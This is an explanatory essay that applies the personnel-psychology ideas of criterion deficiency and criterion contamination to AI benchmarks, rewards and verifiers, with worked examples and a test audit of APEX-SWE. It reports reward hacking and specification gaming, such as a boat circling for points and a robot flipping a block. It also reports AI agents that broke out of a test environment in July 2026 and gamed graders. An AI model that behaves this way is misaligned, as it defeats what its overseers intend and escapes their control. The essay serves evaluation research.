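# Criterion deficiency and criterion contamination in scores for AI systems

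## What are criterion deficiency and criterion contamination?

A measure of performance has criterion deficiency when it leaves out part of the performance it stands for, and criterion contamination when it is affected by something that is not part of that performance. Both terms come from personnel psychology, the study of how employers select, train and appraise workers, and the theory behind them developed around 1950. They apply fairly easily to scores for AI systems. For example, a developer who wants a model that writes good software will in practice check whether its code passes automated tests, which can miss some of what makes software good or give credit for things that have nothing to do with it. Few AI papers use either term, so applying them to an AI score usually means translating its designers' own wording.

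### The ultimate and the actual criterion

A criterion is a standard for judging something else. In the glossary of the McGraw Hill textbook *Psychological Testing and Assessment*, the thing being judged is a test score. For example, an employer gives applicants a reasoning test, hires some of them, and later compares their test scores with a record of how they did at work. That record is the criterion. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the common criteria. If the criterion is poor, a close match between it and the test scores is little evidence that the test is good.

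The key term, "ultimate criterion", comes from Robert L. Thorndike's 1949 book on personnel selection. He defined it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) quotes this definition and comments that the ultimate criterion is an abstraction, far from anything an employer can record. A US Army literature review, the Adjutant General's Office's *Study of the Literature on Criteria* (1952), adds that the ultimate criterion usually has many parts, that people tend to state it in broad terms that are hard to quantify, and that they arrive at it by reasoning about the purpose of the work. The review places intermediate criteria, which analysis or evidence ties to the final goal, below the ultimate criterion, along with immediate criteria, which are the partial measures that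 become available first.

The actual criterion is whatever measure is in use. Brown's *Evaluating Criterion*, a chapter of an online textbook, draws the ultimate and actual criteria as overlapping circles, using an administrative assistant as the example. The ultimate circle holds everything that makes a good assistant, and the actual circle holds everything that affects the employer's measure. Typing speed, punctuality, computer skills and dealings with clients fall in the overlap, which represents criterion relevance, or how far the actual criterion reflects the ultimate one. Filing efficiency, creativity and written and oral communication fall only in the ultimate circle. They matter to the job but don't affect the score, which is criterion deficiency. Criterion contamination comes from liking and attractiveness, which fall only in the actual circle because they can affect an assistant's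 rating but aren't part of doing the job well.

Brown also counts as deficiency the elements that nobody thought of when designing the measure. This makes deficiency hard to disclose fully, since designers can list the elements they left out because of cost but not the ones they did not think of. How much a gap matters depends on how important the missing elements are.

Brown expresses relevance as the percentage of the variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. Variance here is the spread between better and worse workers, so at 100 percent, differences in the score would track differences in real performance exactly. Nobody can calculate this percentage because, as Gottfredson (1991) explains in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, a criterion is the standard for checking a test, but there is generally no further empirical standard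 for checking the criterion. The ultimate criterion is a judgment about what the job is for, and she notes that even workers in the same job find it hard to agree on what good performance is.

Researchers can compare one actual criterion with another. Brown reports a 1995 meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) in which Bommer and colleagues found a corrected correlation of .389 between objective measures of employee performance and subjective ones such as supervisors' ratings. The two kinds of measure therefore share about 15 percent of their variance (.389 squared). At least one kind must be missing much of what it should measure or picking up much that it should not, but the correlation does not show which.

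The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) recounts the best-known warning about these problems, which came from the Second World War. American psychologists built aptitude tests to choose military aircrew and judged the tests by whether men completed advanced training. The tests did very well by that criterion. The Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training with no aptitude requirement, as a control group, and more than 70 percent failed. Every man in the lowest of the nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9 percent in the highest.

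Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins then studied whether such tests also identified good combat pilots. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly wing on and two they would not want flying wing on them. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. The Army Air Force's study, which used strike photographs, administrative actions and ratings of combat effectiveness, had the same result.

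I think the evidence falls a little short of showing that success in training was simply the wrong criterion. A nomination by fellow pilots is itself an actual criterion, and it may reflect friendship as well as skill. The combat pilots had also already passed selection and training, which narrows their range of aptitude and makes any correlation harder to see. But the episode does show that a test can look excellent against one criterion and useless against another, so somebody has to justify the choice of criterion.

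### Brogden and Taylor's four biases

By 1950 psychologists widely accepted that criteria mattered. Brogden and Taylor's *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950) begins with the complaint that they had nevertheless put little effort into the problems of constructing one. The paper's classification has four kinds of bias, which SIOP gives in adapted form:

- Criterion deficiency: the criterion omits elements that matter.
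- Criterion contamination: the criterion takes in extraneous elements.
- Criterion scale unit bias: the units are unequal, so that one point means more in one part of the scale than in another.
- Criterion distortion: whoever combines the elements gives them the wrong weights.

Unequal units are easy to overlook because you can still calculate an average from them. The National Research Council gives an example of 400 imaginary workers whose performance is unacceptable, adequate, above average or superior. To get an average, it codes these labels as 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes the step from unacceptable to adequate count as much as the step from above average to superior. That may be fine for a typing pool, but an airline would probably not accept it for pilots.

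The other three biases fit into one piece of notation. Suppose the ultimate criterion is a weighted sum of elements, v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …, and the actual criterion is a sum over the same elements with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. An element with a positive v and a w of zero is a deficiency. If v is zero and w is not, the element is a contaminant. If both are positive but w is out of proportion to v, the criterion is distorted. So deficiency and contamination are the limiting cases of bad weighting, and near the limits the choice of label is partly a matter of taste. (The sum is a simplification. An assistant who leaks the payroll does not make up for it by typing fast, and no set of weights in a plain sum expresses that very well.)

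### The military's training grades

The US armed forces use a set of tests, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, to decide who may enlist and for which jobs. For years they justified the battery by showing that its scores predicted performance in basic and technical training. Training results were credible, reasonably reliable and already on file.

The training measures were also mostly results on paper-and-pencil tests of knowledge, and the National Research Council uses them to illustrate both faults. It says they may be deficient if they leave out tasks that involve handling equipment, which can be crucial on the job. It says they may also be contaminated, because written tests depend more heavily on verbal ability than the job does. The case for deficiency looks stronger, because the Defense Department had conceded in 1987 that the training tests did not measure important aspects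 of proficiency such as psychomotor ability and problem-solving.

A companion review from the early 1950s, the Army Research Institute's *Study of the Literature on Criteria*, had already recorded both criticisms of knowledge tests, that they usually cover only a part of the job and that their verbal element may bias the result. It criticized course grades more harshly, quoting a description of them as a hodge-podge of characteristics of the individual, the instructor, the course and the situation.

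Gottfredson warns that a service that checks its entry tests against academic criteria may turn away people who have little talent for the classroom but would have done the job well. She still sees some value in training grades, because training is expensive and recruits who cannot get through it are costly. The services eventually responded by developing hands-on tests of the job itself.

The mechanic in the verbal-ability example needs at least enough verbal ability to read the manual, so grades that depend on it too heavily give too much weight to something that is part of the job. Brogden and Taylor call this distortion. The National Research Council counts it as contamination, and its definition of deficiency likewise covers elements that a measure "underrepresents" as well as those it omits. I follow the Council because I use two terms instead of four, and a large excess of weight has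 to be classed under one of them.

The Council's definition of contamination also covers two different mechanisms. The measure may include aspects of performance that are not part of the job, or it may cover the right tasks but be affected by an irrelevant factor, as when an examiner watches a soldier carry out a relevant task and the soldier's race, gender or appearance sways the rating. SIOP gives an example of the second mechanism, in which a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and afterwards rates that employee's decisions more highly. Because the test score has influenced the rating, the two will agree more closely than they should.

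Measures based on counting have the same problem as those based on judgment. Gottfredson reports that critics found production records and sales volume to be only partial measures of performance, which were also contaminated by working conditions outside the worker's control. A salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a better one with a poor territory, and the sales figures don't show how either treated customers.

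### Random error and Messick's terms

Textbooks disagree about whether contamination includes random error. Brown divides contamination into random measurement error and systematic bias. The National Research Council treats random inconsistency as a matter of reliability and limits contamination to irrelevant factors that affect the measure. I use the narrower definition, in which contamination is a systematic influence and random error is unreliability.

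Brown's example makes a decent case for distinguishing random error from contamination. A typist takes the same speed test five times and scores 40, 110, 50, 90 and 76 words a minute. No single result is very reliable, but if the errors are random, the average of about 73 is a fair estimate and further tests will improve it. If the examiner also added ten words a minute for typists with a pleasant manner, averaging more tests would not remove the extra ten words.

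In educational testing, the two faults have other names. Samuel Messick, whose 1989 account of validity became a standard reference, called them construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A construct is a quality, such as reasoning ability, that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from scores. Construct underrepresentation corresponds to deficiency and means that the test covers too little of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance corresponds to contamination and is spread in the scores that comes from something other than the construct. The National Research Council connects the two sets of terms by using Messick's "construct-irrelevant" in its own definition of contamination.

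Messick's vocabulary starts with a quality in the person who takes the test, while Thorndike's starts with a goal that an organization wants to reach. Gottfredson similarly separates the question of which aspect of performance a measure actually captures from the question of whether that aspect serves the organization's goals. A written exam could measure knowledge of engines with no underrepresentation of that construct and still be a deficient criterion for a mechanic.

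### Scores for AI systems

Several kinds of score serve as the actual criterion for AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers use to compare systems. A reward is the number that a model, called the policy, is trained to increase. When no simple rule can produce that number, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs. A rubric is a list of written criteria with weights for grading an output. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an output meets a criterion, for example by running code and checking the result. These can be used together, as when a verifier checks an output against each criterion in a rubric, the weighted total becomes a reward, and the same rubric later serves as a benchmark.

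The analogy with hiring is inexact because a score for an AI system can serve as either the test or the criterion. An employer has an entry test, a later record of performance and a final goal behind both. A company that chooses a model by its benchmark result uses the benchmark much like an entry test, and the criterion is then the model's later work. But developers also treat the score itself as the measure of success, and in training the reward is the only standard that the procedure applies. In these cases the score is the actual criterion, and the ultimate criterion is everything that counts as doing the intended task well.

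In AI research, "contamination" already has another meaning: data contamination, where a model saw test material in training. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use a wider definition and distinguish five routes. The training data may contain the test items, the documents they were written from, data from after an event that an item asks the model to predict, or so many items of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning. The model may also obtain the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web.

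Leaked test items can raise a score even when the scoring rule has no fault. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters scored as well as the much stronger GPT-4 after training on rephrased test items. The answers marked correct were in fact correct. Criterion contamination, by contrast, can affect scores on a test that no model has ever seen. A grader who prefers long answers will prefer them on new questions too, so writing new questions helps against a leak but doesn't remove the grader's bias.

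The distinction is not perfectly clear. Once a model has memorized the answers, its score also depends on its memory of the test, which is outside the ultimate criterion, and Angulo and colleagues describe exposure to the pattern of the items as a failure of construct validity. But they usefully distinguish acquiring answers from gaming the grader. Acquisition changes what the system knows about the answer, while gaming changes how the scorer treats an answer that is already fixed, which makes gaming much closer to a fault in the criterion. Both occurred in the same evaluation runs in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test environment and into outside computer systems. Angulo and colleagues take the incident as a reason to record the two separately.

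An invented example shows both criterion deficiency and criterion contamination. An AI agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It must decide each request correctly and protect customer data, so it must never show one customer another's address or card details. It scores points for correct decisions and for long replies, perhaps because the designers had noticed that careful replies tended to be long. Correct decisions are part of both the ultimate criterion (what the agent should achieve) and the actual criterion (what the score measures). The score is deficient because it leaves out data protection, which is part of the ultimate criterion. It is also contaminated, since it rewards length, which is not. As a result, a long reply that gives the correct decision but reveals another customer's address will score higher than a two-sentence reply that gives the correct decision and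 reveals no one's data.

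## How do the two faults change what a score measures and rewards?

Criterion deficiency and criterion contamination may lead people to rank systems wrongly when they compare scores, and may make a system worse when it is trained to raise its score. Readers can work out both effects by hand for the refund agent, whose score counts correct decisions and reply length but ignores data protection.

### Comparing systems

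Suppose a shop compares many refund agents. Let x₁ be how well an agent decides requests, x₂ how well it protects customer data, and z how long its replies are. The three variables are independent, and each has a variance of 1 across the agents. The ultimate criterion is U = x₁ + x₂, and the score is S = x₁ + z.

U and S are each the sum of two independent parts with variance 1, so each has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. They share only x₁, so their covariance (a measure of how two quantities vary together) equals the variance of x₁, which is 1. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which is 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.50.

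Removing only the contamination leaves S = x₁. The covariance is still 1, but the standard deviation of S drops to 1, so the correlation rises to 1/√2, about 0.71. Removing only the deficiency gives S = x₁ + x₂ + z. The covariance is now 2 and the variance of S is 3, so the correlation is 2/√6, about 0.82. Removing both makes S identical to U, so the correlation is 1.

Deficiency looks like the worse fault here, but that depends on how much the irrelevant feature, reply length, varies. If its variance were 2, removing only the deficiency would give 0.71, the same as removing only the contamination. With any larger variance, fixing the contamination first would be better.

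None of these figures involves random error. A program that checks decisions against an answer key and counts words will give the same replies the same score every time, so the correlation with U will stay at 0.50. Random error with a variance of 1 would lower the correlation to about 0.41, and averaging many runs would only bring it back to 0.50. Narrow error bars on a benchmark result are evidence that the score is stable, but a stable score can still have either fault.

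The harm also depends on which systems the shop compares. For any two agents, the gap in U is the gap in x₁ plus the gap in x₂, while the gap in S is the gap in x₁ plus the gap in z. If both agents protect data equally well and write equally long replies, the gaps in U and S are equal, so the score ranks the pair correctly. It may still mislead the shop about whether to use either agent, since both could leak addresses often enough to be unfit. If the agents protect data equally well, but one is a unit better at decisions and the other's replies are two units longer, the worse agent gets the higher score.

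The National Research Council, drawing on Brogden and Taylor, says that when entry tests are being studied, contamination is most serious if the irrelevant factor is related to the tests, and deficiency is most serious if the omitted part of the job is related to them. It also quotes a 1971 warning by Lee Cronbach that a fault can make one test look better and another look worse. The same could happen when a developer tries out two changes to a refund agent's training, the first improving data protection and the second lengthening replies. The first change would improve the result on U and have no effect on S, while the second would improve the result on S and have no effect on U.

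The correlation of 0.71 between U and a score that counts only decisions assumes that deciding well and protecting data well are independent. If those two qualities correlate at 0.5, the score's correlation with U rises to 0.87. A benchmark's designers can therefore reasonably defend an omission by showing that the omitted quality correlates with the measured one. But that defence covers only the systems they looked at, and the correlation may no longer hold once developers start to train on the score.

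### Making the score a target

Suppose the shop's developers have 12 units of effort to spend on one agent. They spend a units on decisions, b on data protection and c on reply length. Each kind of effort has diminishing returns, represented by a square root, so U = √a + √b and S = √a + √c. With 4 units on each, U and S are both 4.

Maximising S means putting no units into data protection, which adds no points, and dividing all 12 equally between the other two. This raises the score to 2√6, about 4.90, but lowers real performance to √6, about 2.45, because the length of the replies has no value to the shop. The table shows the same calculation for the repaired scores, next to the correlations from the first example.

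| Score | Correlation with U | Effort that maximises it (a, b, c) | U reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 0.50 | 6, 0, 6 | 2.45 |
| Contamination removed | 0.71 | 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 |
| Deficiency removed | 0.82 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| Both removed | 1.00 | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 |

Removing only the contamination leaves the agent at 3.46, worse than the 4 it reached under the even split. Removing only the deficiency leaves it at 4, because a third of the effort still goes on length. As with the correlations, which repair is better depends on the size of the contaminant, and the two tie if length counts √2 times as much as each of the other features.

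Economists and AI researchers often call a score that stands in for a goal a proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a proxy tends to go wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary management. Steven Kerr's management article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, published the same year, is about the same problem. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a paper on incentives for managers, cites Kerr for the mechanism: under strong incentives, resources go where they easily improve measured performance, even if actual output does not improve to match.

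Neither the law nor the title specifies when the trouble starts, and it can start late. Suppose the developers begin with 10 units on data protection and 1 on each of the others, then shift effort from data protection to the others in equal parts. U first rises from 4.16 to 4.24, when the split is 2, 8 and 2, and then falls to 2.45. S rises throughout, from 2 to 4.90. Someone who compared the score with real performance only in the early stages would conclude that it was a good guide. Skalse and colleagues describe roughly similar curves from two earlier sets of experiments, in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

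### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The efforts t cost the worker C(t) and bring the employer a benefit B(t). The employer cannot observe effort directly, only signals of it with random noise, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of signal. The worker chooses whatever effort is personally best under those rates, and dislikes risk to a degree r. The best contract then maximises

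B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income uncertain.

Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, so the measure is deficient. If the test results contain no noise and the teacher would do some of both kinds of teaching anyway, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

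α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of teaching thinking rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how quickly it rises as the teacher puts more effort into basic skills. When the two compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate is below B₁, and can even be negative. When teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is above B₁. The test's omission of thinking can therefore be a reason to pay either less or more for test results.

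Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor can shift attention freely between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job, that he will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. The best linear contract is then a fixed fee, even if the contractor does not mind risk. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his attention into finishing on time. With a fixed fee, he has no reason to favor either part and can follow the owner's wishes.

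They report that electronics firms tended to use their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure, instead of independent agents, who work on stronger incentives. This pattern across firms fits their theory, but other theories might also explain it, and it does not test the assumptions about attention.

The model also allows for contamination, since a signal may respond to activities the employer does not want. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention manipulating accounting figures and, in a footnote, a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating.

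*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the specification of rewards for AI as closely related to this economic problem. The comparison is imperfect because a policy in training has no wage and no inclination to do some of the work for free, and a constant reward gives the training procedure nothing to improve. The nearest equivalent of the fixed fee is probably to train on the score only lightly, or not at all. Risk aversion is a smaller obstacle, because Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their results do not require a risk-averse worker. A later review of the theory, Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001), covers a group of models that leave out risk aversion altogether, including some on what Gibbons calls "get what you pay for" problems.

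In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, the economist George Baker (2002) reduces a performance measure to two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Distortion depends on the angle between two arrows, one for what the employer values and one for what the measure rewards. For the refund agent, the weights on decisions, data protection and length are (1, 1, 0) in the value arrow and (1, 0, 1) in the score arrow. The cosine of the angle is the sum of the products of the matching weights, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. Here that is 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.50, so the angle is 60 degrees. Removing the contamination reduces the angle to 45 degrees, and removing the deficiency instead reduces it to about 35 degrees.

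These cosines equal the correlations in the table because the features are assumed to be independent and to vary equally. Each value of U in the table is 4.90 times the cosine because of the square roots. Since a, b and c add up to 12, the point (√a, √b, √c) always lies on a sphere with a radius of √12, and maximising S moves it to where the score arrow meets the sphere. There, U is the radius times the length of the value arrow times the cosine, or √12 × √2 × cos θ. Other assumptions would break the exact match, but a score that points further away from what its designers value will still tend to be both a worse measure and a worse target.

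In the usual textbook form of the model, the worker is indifferent to risk and the cost of effort is half the sum of the squared efforts. The largest share of the ideal surplus the employer can then achieve equals the squared cosine, which is 25 percent with both faults, 50 percent with the contamination removed and 67 percent with the deficiency removed. To reach 25 percent, the employer pays only half a unit of money per point of score. Removing the contamination raises the best rate to a full unit, even though the score still omits data protection. Contamination is therefore the reason to weaken the incentive in this version, where tasks do not compete for effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher example, the two kinds of teaching do compete, so omitting one from the score is a reason to weaken the incentive.

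Like the correlation, the angle does not distinguish the two faults. A score that counts only decisions is 45 degrees from the shop's values. A score that counts decisions and data protection properly but gives length a weight of √2 is also 45 degrees away, and it needs a different repair.

### How large the loss can be

The refund agent's loss has a limit, because √b cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such a loss has no limit in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are scarce, so raising one attribute far enough means lowering others. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot raises this proxy step by step to its maximum. The proxy rewards only attributes the person values, so the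 model covers deficiency without contamination.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher proxy value by lowering it a little and putting the freed resources into an attribute that the proxy counts, so the process would not have settled. The zero for data protection in the refund example is an instance of this.

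The second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, the condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever path the robot takes. Given some technical assumptions, fairly ordinary diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition.

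If the refund example used logarithms instead of square roots, U would be log a + log b, which falls without limit as b approaches zero. The logarithm is probably a better model than the square root for the harm of leaking every customer's card details.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest when those two are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a utility of 14.1. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, optimizing this proxy raises utility for a while and then lowers it below its starting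 level. The same happens with every other pair of attributes in the proxy.

The model assumes that optimisation continues until the proxy can go no higher. Real training rarely goes that far, but it may be getting closer. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argue that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a specification with a small error can become less safe as algorithms improve. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over. The reward omitted the requirements that the red block be the right way up and sit on the blue one.

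A small contaminant can also cause a large loss, particularly if a system can collect the same reward again and again. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained to race a boat in a computer game. It got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, which was meant to help it learn the route, but it ended up circling and hitting the same blocks.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal example. An agent can pass through an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching a final goal, which gives a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward function also gives a little reward for the intermediate state, a policy that stays there can average M/20 per step. This is more than it would average by pursuing the goal, so the policy with the highest average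 reward never pursues it. Whether a contaminant is small enough to ignore therefore depends on both its weight and how often the system can collect it.

### When is a faulty score harmless?

Nearly every score has some fault, so designers need to know which faults they can tolerate. Skalse and colleagues look for a guarantee that raising a proxy reward will never lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if one policy can do better than another on the first reward but worse on the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable and the guarantee holds.

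Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is deficient but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another set that is worth more to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe in this setting when everything left out is together worth no more than any single thing the reward counts.

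A similar rule applies to contamination. Suppose the reward counts all three rooms and adds 0.1 points for playing a tune. The tune can only break ties between equally good cleaning jobs. If it were worth 1.1 points, a robot that played it and cleaned nothing would score higher than one that cleaned a room without playing it.

The guarantees in both examples fail once a policy can clean a room with some probability, rather than always or never. Under the reward that ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the kitchen every time is worth 1 to the owner but scores 0, while cleaning only the attic half the time is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5. If playing the tune adds 0.1 points, a robot that plays it and cleans the attic 95 percent of the time scores 1.05, while a silent robot that always cleans the attic scores 1.

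Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a set of policies includes all small variations around some policy, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all the policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a sum over states and actions, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state (later occasions count for less). Each reward is therefore an arrow in the space of these frequencies, as in Baker's account. If two arrows point in different directions, some change in the frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The result still holds for sets restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain all the small variations around some policy.

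With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and differs from the true reward, provided the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition, which the original theorem lacked. The paper also examines systems that plan in an imperfect simulation of the world. Even if the reward is correct, the simulation can reverse the order of two policies, and a finite list of policies no longer guarantees a safe alternative.

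The theorem is of limited use for telling good scores from bad, because it implies that almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. For example, it would penalize a dishwashing reward for giving nothing to a very elaborate policy that solves climate change, even though no training run on dishes would find that policy. They also stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, citing experiments in which Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings.

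Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts from a base policy, such as the model before training, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that this policy produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition so that a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. For the refund agent, the even split can serve as the base policy, with a U of 4. The score with both faults is then hackable, because maximising it gives a U of 2.45, and so is the score with only the contamination removed (3.46). The score with only the deficiency removed is not hackable, because maximising it gives a U of 4. It is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the even split gets 6 on that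 score and the ideal split gets 4.90. Comparing with the base policy seems more useful to a developer who wants to know whether training will do harm, though a score could pass this test and still lead the agent to waste a third of its effort.

Designers can also make a deficient score safer by limiting what the system can change, without adding the missing attributes to the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy scores the others correctly, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. Suppose the refund agent's developers fix the effort on data protection at 4 units and train on decisions alone. The remaining 8 units go to decisions and U reaches 4.83, close to the ideal 4.90. This method does not remove contamination. If length still counts, the agent splits the 8 units equally between decisions and length,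 and U stays at 4.

Another option is to change the proxy along the way. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's approach, the person chooses the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use, lets the robot work briefly, and then chooses again. Each step brings a real gain as long as it is small and the robot does not waste resources. If the robot might waste resources, the worst case is bad enough that the person does best to switch it off at once. The person also has to know which attributes matter most at each step, so an attribute nobody has thought of is still a problem. Keeping such an attribute constant is no easier, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that effects on a large and unknown set of attributes are hard to reliably avoid.

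### Training towards the tasks that benchmarks cover

A score can shape a single system during training, and a public benchmark can also shape what developers choose to work on, since a high place on a leaderboard brings customers and investment. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, studies developers who know which tasks a benchmark covers and concentrate their training on those. They can do this without seeing any test questions. The underlying fault is deficiency, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that matter and those tasks get less attention than they deserve. It is neither data contamination nor a trick on the grader, since the model does get better at the covered tasks.

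Truong and colleagues model evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task in a finite set has a weight for its relevance to society, and the evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate scores, the developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator runs the test. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set that leaves out some tasks, no scoring rule can guarantee that the developer chooses the best model for society, because the developer has no reason to work on tasks outside the set.

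One proposal is for the evaluator to keep its tasks private and draw one at random. The developer then does best by maximising expected performance over all the tasks it believes might come up. The remaining loss to society is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, and TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and the true task weights. If the beliefs match the weights, the loss is zero, even on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

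If a published benchmark for the refund agent tests only decisions, the developer puts all 12 units of effort into decisions and U is 3.46. If the developer thinks a private benchmark is equally likely to test decisions or data protection, it splits the effort evenly and U is 4.90. If it thinks the chance of a data protection test is only 10 percent, it puts about 0.15 units into data protection and U is 3.83. Even that little effort raises U noticeably because of the square root.

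Secrecy helps only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows, or is at least unsure of it. If the developer is confident that nobody can test data protection, secrecy changes nothing. A score from one random task is also very noisy. Using k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but the developer also learns more about what the evaluator tests, and after enough rounds can specialise again.

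Truong and colleagues give an upper limit for the resulting loss, assuming the developer starts with the right beliefs and knows every task. After t rounds, the loss is at most 4B × kt/(kt + N), where k is the number of tasks drawn per round and N is the number of tasks in existence. If k is 10 and N is 1,000, the fraction kt/(kt + N) is about 9 percent after 10 rounds and 50 percent after 100. The actual loss could be much smaller than this limit. New questions of the same kinds would not stop the loss from growing, because the developer is learning which kinds of task the evaluator uses. The evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that the benchmark did not cover, and needs outside feedback to identify them.

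## What do scores for AI systems leave out?

Even when a benchmark includes the right kinds of task, it may grade only part of what each task requires. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined three benchmarks of office and software work, comparing the work product each task requires the agent to hand over with the part of it that the score checks. In all three, the score covered less than the task required. The paper doesn't call this criterion deficiency, but it fits the definition.

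### The upload task in APEX-SWE

The clearest case comes from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. In one task, the agent gets a file of user records, users.csv, and must write a Python script that uploads it to a dated location in a local imitation of Amazon's S3 storage service. Six automated tests determine whether the agent passes. They check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with users.csv.

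Hua and colleagues ran the benchmark's reference solution and three altered versions of it against these tests. One altered script uploaded five dummy users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All four scripts passed all six tests. Adding a single check that compared the uploaded rows with users.csv made the three altered scripts fail, while the reference solution still passed and the task needed no change.

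The five dummy users came from an internal specification that did not match the instructions the agent sees, which might explain why nobody wrote a test against the real file. The task's public rubric lists reading users.csv as a criterion, but it doesn't compare the rows either, and only the tests determine whether the agent passes.

The experiment shows that wrong output can pass the tests, but not that AI agents produce such output. If every agent that passes also uploads the right rows, the omission does not affect their ranking. It would matter more in training, because a policy rewarded by these six tests would get no extra reward for copying the records correctly.

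### The audit of 25 tasks

To find out how common the problem was, Hua and colleagues read the test code for all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, in which an agent connects cloud and business services. For each task, they identified the main deliverable and the source that determines its contents, such as a data file or the records in a ticketing system. They coded a task's tests as "full" if the tests checked everything in the deliverable that the source determines, "partial" if they checked some of it, and "none" if they checked only things that do not depend on the source, such as whether a file exists or whether the output's figures agree with one another.

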